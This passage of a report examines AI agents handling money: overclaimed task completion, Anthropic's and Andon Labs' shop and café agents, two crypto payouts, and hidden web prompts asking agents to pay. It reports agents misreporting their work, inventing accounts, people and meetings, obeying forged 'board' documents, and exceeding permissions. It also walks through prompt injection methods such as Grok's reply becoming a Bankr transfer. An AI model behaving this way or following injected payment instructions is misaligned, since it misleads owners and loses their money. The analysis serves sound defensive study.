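Yin and colleagues got better results by training the model on pairs of replies to prefer the honest one, a method called direct preference optimisation. The hallucination rate fell to 55.8% when the model had no tools and to 71.4% when it had an unsuitable one. But its score on ordinary tool tasks also fell by about a quarter, from 0.45 to 0.34. The training pairs included cases where the tool was available and refusing was the wrong answer, to keep the model from refusing too often. The score doesn't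 separate refusals from other failures, so the number of tasks the model wrongly declined is unknown.

OpenAI has also trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after OpenAI introduced this training. The models claimed a full review in 48.4% of the cases where they had not done one, and were misleading in 93.6%. Without a version that lacked the training for comparison, it is impossible to say how much the training helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

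Anthropic's figures are much lower. On a shared set of training tasks, its classifier flagged Opus 4.6 for lying about its own work in 0.59% of attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 0.18%. Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5, which came out between the two, explicitly overclaimed in 73.6% of its incomplete reviews. Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Anthropic's rates cover all attempts, including successful ones, and count only clear-cut lies, while Smyth and colleagues' rate covers only unfinished work. The second kind of rate is more relevant to a supplier waiting for money, because it measures how often an agent overclaims when it hasn't finished its task.

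### Requiring a receipt before the agent says "paid"

Software can also check an agent's claims without changing the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software running an agent's tools create a signed receipt for every call. The receipt records which tool ran, when it ran, a digital fingerprint of its input and output, and facts from the result, such as prices and dates. A checker compares the agent's statements with the receipts to find invented calls, which have no receipt, and misreported results, which don't match their receipts.

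In the carpenter's case, the email program would hold back any message stating that $500 had been sent until it found a matching receipt. There would be no receipt, so the email would never go out. If an agent does have a payment tool, the receipt should come from the payment service, because a tool left in test mode could produce a receipt without sending any money.

Some systems check tool calls before they run, but this would miss the false email to the carpenter, because the agent makes no payment call and its call to the email program is valid. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents, and it proposes checking calls against the agent's actual surroundings before they run. That could stop a payment call with an invented account number.

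Asking another AI model whether the agent succeeded is less reliable than checking a receipt. Advani found that AI judges tend to treat long, complicated action sequences as a sign of success, an impression that also misleads people. The AI judge in the flight-booking study generally identified false claims, using specific criteria and the record of tool calls. For example, it could check whether an email to a new employee had the staff handbook attached. A judge of payment claims would likewise need the payment service's records, and with those records, ordinary software can compare the payee and the amount.

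None of these studies measured the drawbacks of a receipt rule for payments, but some are predictable. If the rule requires settlement, an honest agent has to stay silent for days after the bank approves a card payment. If the rule requires only approval, the agent may say "paid" about money that never arrives. The rule could avoid both problems by allowing only the wording that the receipt supports, such as "the bank has approved the payment".

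Wording is also the rule's weak point, because a filter that looks for "paid" would let through "the money is on its way". A company could avoid this problem by having the payment service send all payment notices and telling suppliers to rely on nothing else. Promises are harder to deal with. No receipt could confirm or contradict "I will send $500 tomorrow", because the payment hasn't happened yet, so the software would have to check whether the agent has the funds and the permission to make the promise.

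## Shop and café agents that handled real money

Andon Labs, whose agents paid the gym assembler and the San Francisco painters, has put AI agents in charge of steadily larger businesses. It started in 2025 with a fridge in Anthropic's office, and in 2026 it opened a shop and a café. These agents dealt with real customers and real money for weeks or months, which gave them far more chances to misuse money than an agent gets in a short experiment. According to the published accounts, they had permission to spend most of the money they wasted.

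### A month running an office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for about a month. The staff called the agent Claudius. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions. Under them, Claudius owned the business, was supposed to earn a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also included its opening balance, how much stock would fit, and a direction not to order far more than that.

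Claudius could search the web, change the checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack. It kept notes on things like the shop's balance, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. It also had an email tool for ordering from wholesalers and booking people to refill the fridge. The tool could not send real email. Andon Labs received the messages and played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

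The customers and goods were real, but every order went to someone who was in on the experiment. The trial therefore couldn't show how Claudius would handle a dishonest supplier, or whether it would leave an outside supplier unpaid.

Customers could pay through Venmo, a US payment app. For a time, Claudius told them to send their money to a Venmo account it had made up. Anthropic lists this as a hallucination and doesn't explain how it began. Claudius may not have been given the correct account, since the published part of its instructions includes a name, an email address and two street addresses but no Venmo account.

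A customer who searched for the invented account would probably have found nothing and kept the money. The shop therefore stood to lose more than the customer, especially if the customer had already taken the drink. If the name had belonged to a stranger, the result would have been worse, because the customer could have paid the wrong person and still owed the shop. Anthropic reports no loss of either kind.

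Claudius also invented people and events. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign its original contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

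The episode ended after Claudius worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Claudius then wrote in its notes that Anthropic's security staff had met with it and told it that someone had modified it as a joke. No such meeting took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, though it concedes that the setup was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius believed it was using email when it was on Slack. Claudius also relied on its notes for the shop's balances. Because the notes contained a false entry, an owner could not have used them alone to find out what the shop had agreed to or paid.

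The shop lost more than $200 over the month, according to Anthropic's chart of its net worth. The steepest drop came from metal cubes. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others requested them too, and Claudius sold many for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without researching them. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave away some items, including a cube. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. These were bad business decisions, but Anthropic had asked Claudius to choose the stock and set the prices.

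### New tools and an AI supervisor

Anthropic reports in its follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), that it moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools. A customer database tracked orders and deliveries, and the inventory system now always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item. A person still had to complete its purchases.

Anthropic also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time of any new product a customer requested before it answered. Its prices went up and its promised waits got longer, and both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, even as the business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Some of the improvement may have come from a change in its customers, Anthropic's employees, who had begun to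 tire of pestering Claudius for deals.

The supervisor was less successful. Anthropic installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and Seymour told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale.

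Seymour's figures were sometimes wrong. In one message it reported sales of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of Seymour, its chief executive. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so approval by one was a poor check on the other.

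Both agents overlooked a US law of 1958 that bans trading in onion futures. An engineer at Anthropic asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents each, $260 in all, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price turned out higher or lower. If the price had doubled, the shop would have owed the engineer $260. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out the law.

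Claudius also tried to hire an employee as its security officer after that employee reported thefts from the fridge. It began negotiating a wage and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum, but never paid anything. When a colleague told Claudius that it had no authority to employ people, it answered that the chief executive would have to approve the job anyway.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

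Anthropic's staff were tiring of the game, so the company put Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and let reporters test the setups from both phases. Claudius gave away its goods and bought a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). It lost hundreds of dollars, according to the title of an earlier story linked from Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

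The supervising agent, Seymour, did not prevent this. According to the Journal, Claudius received an official-looking document, evidently written with AI, in which the company's board suspended Seymour's approval powers and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, which resisted at first but accepted the board's decision after the two discussed it, and everything became free.

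Something similar had already happened at Anthropic, during a vote on what to call the chief executive. An employee with no evidence persuaded Claudius that a whole section of the company had voted for one name, and Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the real chief executive. The experimenters had to give the post back to Seymour. In both cases the agents took an outsider's word for who was in charge. A rule that the chief executive must approve spending offers little protection if a customer can replace the chief executive or suspend its powers by sending a message.

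These attackers were determined and having fun, and an ordinary shop has fewer people like them. But they could win only small prizes, and a real business that held more money would attract people with stronger reasons to try.

### Luna's card and bank account

Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, a corporate card. Luna, at first built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. According to SFist (2026), the company had a three-year lease and told Luna to keep its spending on the card below $100,000, and the founders didn't expect the shop to be lucrative.

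Luna had a card and, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, authority over stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and the choice of two human employees. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published 13 days after the opening, Luna lists a bank account and a procurement system among its tools. Luna writes that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and agreed to sell artists' work on consignment, all without a human approving it first. It took problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board", meaning the people above it.

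Luna's own account is not very strong evidence, because agents readily misreport their actions. Sceptics on the forum Hacker News had asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, and Luna gave a few examples instead. A reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, had the opposite impression and wrote in September that Luna needs people to "rubber stamp" its decisions. Both accounts could be partly right if Luna buys stock freely and people review larger decisions. Andon Labs does not appear to have published an amount above which Luna must ask for approval.

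The evidence of human review is firmer for staffing. In August an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts was dismissed. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had claimed in its April post that it could technically fire people, but in practice it had to wait for the company, which formally employed the staff.

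An agent that forgets an attendance policy could also forget a spending rule. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna placed "large unnecessary orders" in the first two weeks and made mistakes in the staff schedule. Luna told the station that it could make a profit within three months, which its founders rightly thought unlikely. The SFGate reporter, who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, found board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and no other customers.

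The clearest misuse of the shop's money was by a human, the dismissed employee, who according to SFGate had also charged snacks to the store's credit card.

Luna had spent about $13,000 within its first few weeks. By September, the shop's screens showed $60,000 left of the original $100,000, and revenue was far below what Andon Labs was paying to run the model. At that rate of spending, about $8,000 a month, the money would last until roughly the spring of 2027, with about two years left on the lease. A photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet. It could be the remaining money, which would mean that spending had sped up sharply, or something else, such as total sales.

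### Mona's café in Stockholm

Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, began trading in Stockholm the same month on a much smaller budget of just over $21,000. Andon Labs asked it to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details by itself. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona read the lease and listed tasks in order of priority, including a food registration and a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. It then advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants and hired two.

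Mona also arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), which cites an Associated Press report. Mona could order stock. As with Luna, no published figure gives the amount above which a purchase would need a person's approval. An Andon Labs employee nearby looks after the till and the technical side but rarely visits, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

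The baristas soon displayed Mona's strange purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of an order for 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also sometimes ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

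Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs put the repeated orders down to lost records of earlier purchases. If so, Mona had lost track of gloves it really had bought, whereas Claudius invented a contract signing. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) mentions lying to suppliers, but attributes it to earlier AI pilots.

By early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to the Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Landymore blames needless supplies for the missing money, but the purchases in the Hall of Shame were mostly cheap. Even at ten cents each, 3,000 gloves would cost only $300. The Associated Press more convincingly attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the same budget, it would be about four fifths of the roughly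 $16,000 Mona had spent, and a tenant can usually hope to get a deposit back.

The café later had too few customers. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings. In its first two weeks or so, the café had taken in an average of about $400 a day, which would require ten customers to spend $40 each.

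### Evidence from a single company

All of these businesses belong to one small group of experiments. Andon Labs was involved in each of them and benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market except as marketing for the startup. In September 2026 the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses to run its own autonomous businesses, so it now has a product to sell in addition to its research.

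Funny mistakes are good publicity for such a company, so it has less reason to hide them. Journalists also repeat the story of the exploding eggs more readily than they would an account of routine bread orders. The errors reported in the press may therefore be a poor guide to how often the agents bought badly, or to which errors cost the most. Full purchase records would answer both questions.

The human staff also make the agents hard to judge, because the agents could have done worse without their help. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers, according to Fortune (2026). But Felix Carson, who works in Luna's shop, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions when following them would leave the sales floor empty. Anthropic acknowledges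 that people had to help Claudius and the agents working with it out of awkward situations with customers.

The models have also changed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is now outdated for a shop agent, and by December the tablet in Luna's shop listed its model as Claude Fable 5.2. The invented Venmo account is weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistake, but it does show what can happen when an agent makes it in a working business, where customers act on it. Luna's change of model doesn't allow a useful comparison, because the shop's stock, staff and customers had also changed since April.

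### Permitted spending and unauthorised spending

The table sorts the main incidents by whether the business's money moved and whether the buyer had permission. It leaves out the Venmo account and the invented contract, which were false statements and involved no purchase.

| Incident | Did money move? | Did the buyer have permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius buys metal cubes and sells them below cost | Yes | Yes |
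| Claudius offers an employee a security job | No | No |
| Seymour proposes the onion contract | No | It could approve deals, but this one was illegal |
| Claudius buys a PlayStation in the Journal's newsroom | Yes | Doubtful |
| Luna places large, unnecessary orders | Yes | Yes |
| An employee charges snacks to Luna's store card | Yes | No |
| Mona buys 3,000 gloves and 120 eggs | Yes | Yes |

Claudius, Luna and Mona all had the job of choosing what to buy, so an order for too many gloves was within their authority, even though no sensible owner would have wanted it. If the owner had told Mona not to buy more than a month's supplies, the same order would have been an own-error transfer. Claudius did have a roughly similar instruction, about the capacity of the fridge and the storeroom, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that buying the cubes broke it.

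The instruction to "make a profit" is harder to classify. All three agents had that goal, and all three lost money, at least at first. But a shopkeeper can lose money without spending beyond their authority, so it makes more sense to treat profit as the aim and judge authority by the narrower terms, such as the budget, the kinds of goods and the power to hire.

The PlayStation is the most doubtful purchase. Anthropic had encouraged Claudius to stock unusual items, and an expensive games console is one. But an agent that lets customers talk it into buying a console, in a newsroom where it is giving its goods away, is no longer running a shop in any sense its principal intended. The purchase was an induced transfer if the reporters got the console with a false story, but closer to the purchase of the metal cubes if they simply asked for it.

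### What a total budget stopped

A total budget limits how much an agent can waste, if something enforces it. Mona could make enough bad purchases to fill the Hall of Shame several times and still not spend more than $21,000 of its owner's money. The founders expected the experiment to lose money, so that limit may have been all the protection they wanted.

The budget limit would not have blocked the gloves, the bread or the employee's snacks, because each purchase was small compared with the money left. A limit on the quantity of each item would have caught the gloves, and a list of what the café already had in stock would have caught the repeated orders. Neither would have caught the 120 eggs, because the café had no stove but the order would have been normal for one that did.

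The budgets also left out some of the cost. Andon Labs signed Luna's three-year lease and formally employs the shop's workers on guaranteed pay, so it would still owe rent and wages if Luna's money ran out. It also had to pay for running the models, and on many days Mona's model fees were at least as large as the café's takings. It isn't clear which of these costs Andon Labs counted against the budgets. Mona's café was still open in November, six months after its original money had fallen below $5,000, so either it spent very little or the company added money. If the company refills a budget whenever it runs low, the budget prompts it to check the accounts but doesn't limit total spending.

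A spending limit is also more reliable when the bank enforces it by declining the card, because an agent can forget an instruction, as Luna forgot its attendance policy. According to SFist, Andon Labs told Luna that its limit was $100,000, and Claudius was warned about bankruptcy in its instructions.

Even a limit that the bank enforces covers only money that has been paid, and wholesalers often deliver first and bill later. Suppose a café agent has $4,800 left and orders $3,000 of coffee from one wholesaler on 30 days' credit. Its balance is still $4,800, so a week later it orders $3,000 of pastries from another. No payment has gone over the limit, but when the bills arrive, the café owes $6,000, and one of the wholesalers will be paid late or not at all. To prevent this, the café would have to subtract each order from the budget as soon as it was placed. That requires a reliable list of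 outstanding orders, and Petersson says Mona forgets what it has ordered.

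## Crypto agents that sent real money to strangers

The shop and café agents wasted money slowly, on goods they were allowed to buy. In 2026, two agents that used cryptocurrency each paid out far more in a single transfer. In February, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens that its developer valued at about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $300. In May, an outsider obtained tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000 from a wallet assigned to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people on the social network X.

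A crypto wallet's payment credential is its private key, a secret number that lets its holder sign transfers from a particular address. Signed transfers go to the payee without passing through a bank.

### How Lobstar Wilde sent 52 million tokens by mistake

Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, built Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, the software behind the Manchester meetup's agent. On 20 February he gave Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the Solana network's currency. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he told the agent to turn the money into $1 million and make no mistakes. But in his own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun.

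Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to it. When people begged from the agent on X, it would often buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and post a mocking comment. Pash knew about this and found it funny.

On Sunday 22 February, Pash noticed that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. One of its tool calls had a name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The faulty call stayed in the conversation, so the provider rejected every new request.

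To avoid losing memories when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to a file, then has the model summarise the older messages. The crash came before the conversation was long enough to trigger this. Pash tried to start the summary by hand, but that also needed a reply from the model, and he got the same error.

So he opened a new session. The agent still had its long-term notes and the files describing its personality and tools, but it had never written down that its wallet already contained about 52 million LOBSTAR. Pash told it to read its old conversations, and it relearned its habit of tipping beggars but not what it owned. Within minutes it seemed to him the same as before the crash, so he had no obvious reason to keep it away from the wallet.

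Pash reconstructs the mistake as follows:

1. An X user called treasure David told the agent that his uncle had tetanus and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment.
2. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of LOBSTAR to send him.
3. It checked its balance after the purchase, but not before, and found 52 million tokens.
4. It assumed that it had just bought all of them, and sent them all.

At that day's price, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, so the agent sent nearly 1,500 times the intended amount. The public record of its purchase would have shown the right number.

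Pash's account is detailed and plausible, but he is the agent's developer, and the agent reportedly gave a different explanation. According to CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request*, the agent blamed its inability to do real arithmetic without hallucinating. Both explanations could be true. The lost memory explains why the agent didn't expect the old tokens, but an agent with a better sense of quantity would have noticed that $300 was unlikely to have bought a twentieth of the entire supply.

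Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt, as Godbole (2026) reported in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*. The token's price rose 32% in a day, and the agent's wallet, which had started with $50,000, held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. One user pointed out that the recipient had passed the proceeds to another wallet that already held $50,000. An ordinary trader might well do that, and profiting from a mistake doesn't prove that someone planned it. The transfer is on the public record, so only its explanation depends on Pash's word.

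If the explanation is right, this was an own-error transfer. The uncle story may have been false, but it accounts only for the $300, a kind of gift that Pash tolerated. Nothing suggests that treasure David was trying to get more than he asked for. The agent did not mean to give away everything, and Pash, who had told it to make no mistakes, had hardly agreed to this one. One could still argue that the agent broke no rule, because Pash had set no maximum for gifts.

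### Why $442,000 of tokens sold for $40,000

The agent posted a display of the transaction that valued the gift at $441,788, which Pash rounded up to $450,000. But the agent itself spoke of "a quarter million dollars", and ForkLog also put the value at about $250,000. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

The highest figures come from multiplying the number of tokens by the latest market price. That works for a small sale, but LOBSTAR traded through a pool, a shared stock of LOBSTAR and SOL that people use to swap one for the other. Each sale of LOBSTAR adds tokens to the pool and takes SOL out, which lowers the price for the next token sold.

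Pools of this type commonly set prices by keeping the product of their two holdings constant. CryptoRank reports that the LOBSTAR pool had $300,000 in it at the time. If that counts both halves, it held about $150,000 in SOL and, at the quoted price of 0.85 cents, about 18 million tokens. A sale of 52 million would bring the tokens to 70 million, so the SOL would have to fall to 18/70 of its former amount, or just under $39,000. The seller would receive about $111,000 before fees. No sale, however large, could have brought in more than the $150,000 in SOL that the pool held.

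This rough estimate is still nearly three times what the recipient received. The pool may have been smaller when he sold. A pool of about $90,000 would have paid him roughly $40,000. Other holders could also have seen the public transfer and sold before he did.

The agent's lower figure of a quarter of a million is harder to explain. The agent may have used an earlier token price, since such prices change by the minute, or it may have been wrong, as it was when it said in the same post that it had meant to send "four dollars".

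The $450,000 figure overstates Pash's loss. The tokens had cost him nothing, and if his agent had tried to sell them all that afternoon, it would have had to use the same pool. Selling slowly might have brought in much more. SolanaFloor later valued the tokens at almost $550,000, but both figures are based on market prices that a large sale would have pushed down.

### How Grok's reply became a payment order

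Bankr is a service that trades and sends cryptocurrency on written instructions, including public posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, including Grok's. Bankr said that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet", in a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. This rule is reasonable for a person's account, but Grok answers questions from the public, so a stranger can influence what its account posts.

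Bankr had already had trouble with this arrangement. Its bot stopped responding to Grok in March 2025 after the chatbot unintentionally created new tokens through it, according to OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025).

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the May 2026 theft from public posts and the transaction record. First, Grok's wallet acquired a Bankr membership token, which reportedly expanded its power to make transfers. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker had sent the token as a gift. The attacker then posted a message to Grok containing a disguised payment instruction. Grok replied publicly, restating the instruction in plain English and addressing it to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. The attacker's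 message has since disappeared, so its exact wording is uncertain.

Grok's only part in the transfer was a reply on X, and it did not hold the private key. The invented carpenter's agent also only wrote a message about money, but no money moved. Grok's message led to a payment because another system was reading it and could send money.

Bankr could identify Grok's account as the source of the order, but it did not establish whether anyone entitled to spend the money wanted the payment. According to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, the security firm SlowMist said the failure occurred because Bankr turned Grok's text directly into a transfer without properly checking the user's identity or intent.

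It is unclear who the principal was. Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. Bankr says it doesn't hold the keys, but BitcoinWorld describes the wallet as custodial, which would mean Bankr held them for the user. Either way, the wallet seems to have had a large balance and nobody watching over it.

Someone induced the transfer, which an earlier version of Bankr's agent would have prevented. That version ignored all replies from Grok so that one language model could not pass malicious instructions to another. The developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent, and have since added a stricter version.

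Lobstar Wilde and Bankr both paid from wallets they were meant to use. By contrast, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model spent test tokens of little real-world value without permission.

### The money that came back

The DRB was worth about $174,000 when it left Grok's wallet. The attacker moved it to a second wallet and sold it. The attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

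Bankr later announced that 80% of the funds had come back. BitcoinWorld reports that 80% to 88% was repaid, in two other currencies, USDC and ETH. If Bankr's figure refers to the value at the time of the transfer, about $139,000 came back and $35,000 did not.

Some reports describe the 20% that was not returned as an informal "bug bounty", the reward a company pays to someone who reports a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description and called the incident theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery depended more on the attacker's failure to hide his identity than on any feature of the payment system. Bankr left the remaining 20% for discussion with the DRB community.

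The man who received Lobstar Wilde's money had not broken into anything, and no report mentions him returning any of it. The agent kept its wallet and spent the rest of the day hiring people for small errands, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. Pash says it paid them $500 each and disqualified three who had faked their evidence.

### Why no bank or card network could reverse the transfers

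A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. To make a transfer, the wallet's software writes a message naming the token, the amount and the recipient's address, signs it with the private key, and broadcasts it. The computers that maintain the record, called validators on Solana, check that the signature is genuine and that the sender's address holds enough tokens. If so, they add the transfer to a new block of transactions. They don't check who the recipient is or whether the owner meant to send that amount.

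On most networks, a transfer in a new block can still be undone because the network can discard its newest blocks, according to Allium, a blockchain data company. Anza's *Solana Commitment Status* describes the three stages that Solana used when Lobstar Wilde made its gift. A block was "processed" when a computer on the network had received it, "confirmed" when validators holding at least 66% of the voting stake had voted for it, and "finalized" when at least 31 more confirmed blocks had been built on top of it.

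Reaching the last stage took about 12.8 seconds. According to Tatum's *Solana*, an upgrade on 21 October 2026 replaced this system with one in which "confirmed" and "finalized" mean the same thing, with a target of finalising a block in about 150 milliseconds. Even the slower system gave Pash almost no time to react, and he could not have cancelled the payment in that time anyway, because the network discards a block when its validators settle on a different one, not at a sender's request.

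Chainlink's *Understanding Blockchain Finality* explains that nobody can change or reverse a transfer once it is final. A card network can undo a purchase because banks keep both sides' accounts and have agreed on rules for moving the money back. LOBSTAR and DRB passed directly from one address to another, with no central authority clearing the transfers and no bank holding a balance it could correct. The tokens could be returned only if the recipient chose to sign a new transfer, as Grok's attacker eventually did.

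Some tokens have an issuer that can freeze them. The best-known are USDT and USDC, which are meant to stay worth one dollar each. On 29 October 2026, thieves emptied wallets belonging to the exchange Binance. The issuers froze about 1.18 billion USDT and 823 million USDC at the first address that received them, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*. ETH has no issuer that can freeze it, so the thieves kept control of the 195,460 ETH they took. Freezing stops a thief from spending the tokens but doesn't return them to the victim. It also has to happen before the thief swaps them for something else, and both of the agents' recipients sold very quickly.

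### Which control would have stopped each payment

Four simple controls might have helped. The table considers each one alone.

| Control | Lobstar Wilde's gift | The transfer from Grok's wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Balance check | Yes, if it compared the balance before and after the purchase | No, because the wallet really held the tokens |
| Cap on each payment | Yes, if the cap counted LOBSTAR at its dollar value | Partly, because the attacker could have repeated a smaller order |
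| List of approved payees | Yes, but it would also have blocked every gift to a stranger | Yes, if outsiders could not add to the list |
| Separate confirmation | Probably, if a person saw the dollar value | Only if somebody was responsible for the wallet |

A cap was the best choice for Lobstar Wilde. The agent's gifts were worth about $300 and its later payments for errands $500, so a cap of $1,000 would have allowed all of them and blocked the mistake. The cap would have to apply to every token in the wallet, because the agent paid in LOBSTAR and a limit on SOL alone would not have stopped it.

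The agent did check its balance, but it drew the wrong conclusion from the number. A balance check would have prevented the error only if it had also recorded the earlier balance, or if ordinary software had done the subtraction. A cap would have stopped the payment without anyone having to foresee this particular confusion.

Asking Pash to confirm every gift would also have worked, if he read the requests. A request to send $441,788 would surely have alarmed him, but the same request written as 52 million LOBSTAR might not have. Confirming dozens of $300 gifts would also have been tedious, and people who repeatedly approve the same kind of request tend to stop reading them.

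A list of approved payees would have protected Grok's wallet better than a cap. The order was to pay a new address, and software outside the language model could have refused it however convincing the text was. CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation already described such lists, along with a read-only mode that prevents transfers. These settings help only if somebody turns them on, and Grok's wallet apparently had nobody to do that. The attacker had also expanded the wallet's powers by sending it a gift, and a list that outsiders could extend in a similar way would have offered no protection.

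Asking Grok's account to confirm the transfer would have had the same problem, because the attacker could have tried to get a second reply the same way as the first. Bankr would have needed to ask a person, through a channel other than Grok's public posts.

The rule against Grok's replies that Bankr lost would have stopped this theft with less effort than any of the four measures, but it covers only one chatbot. Any other account that posts a language model's answers could have the same weakness. After the theft, Bankr also added a setting that lets an account's owner disable payment orders from X replies.

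### Web pages that ask agents for $3

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described a much smaller attack in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. A website made to look like documentation for programming software contains instructions, invisible to human visitors, for AI agents to buy a $3 licence by card or with about 0.0012 ETH. An agent that pays in ETH receives a fake licence key.

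Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit and tested it with 26 models. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in a sandbox with no real funds.

Zscaler identifies no agent outside its own test that paid, and no owner who lost money. The attacker's ETH address had received money, but in larger amounts than those requested on the site, so the payments probably came from something else. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, nevertheless says that the attacks caused financial losses.

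Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the sums of $1 to $5 may be meant to stay within agents' usual spending limits (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). A $1,000 cap on each payment would have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens but would not block a $3 payment. Banker recommends that a person approve every financial transaction, which would catch the $3 licence if that person asked what it was for.

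## A written payment rule compared with a check in software

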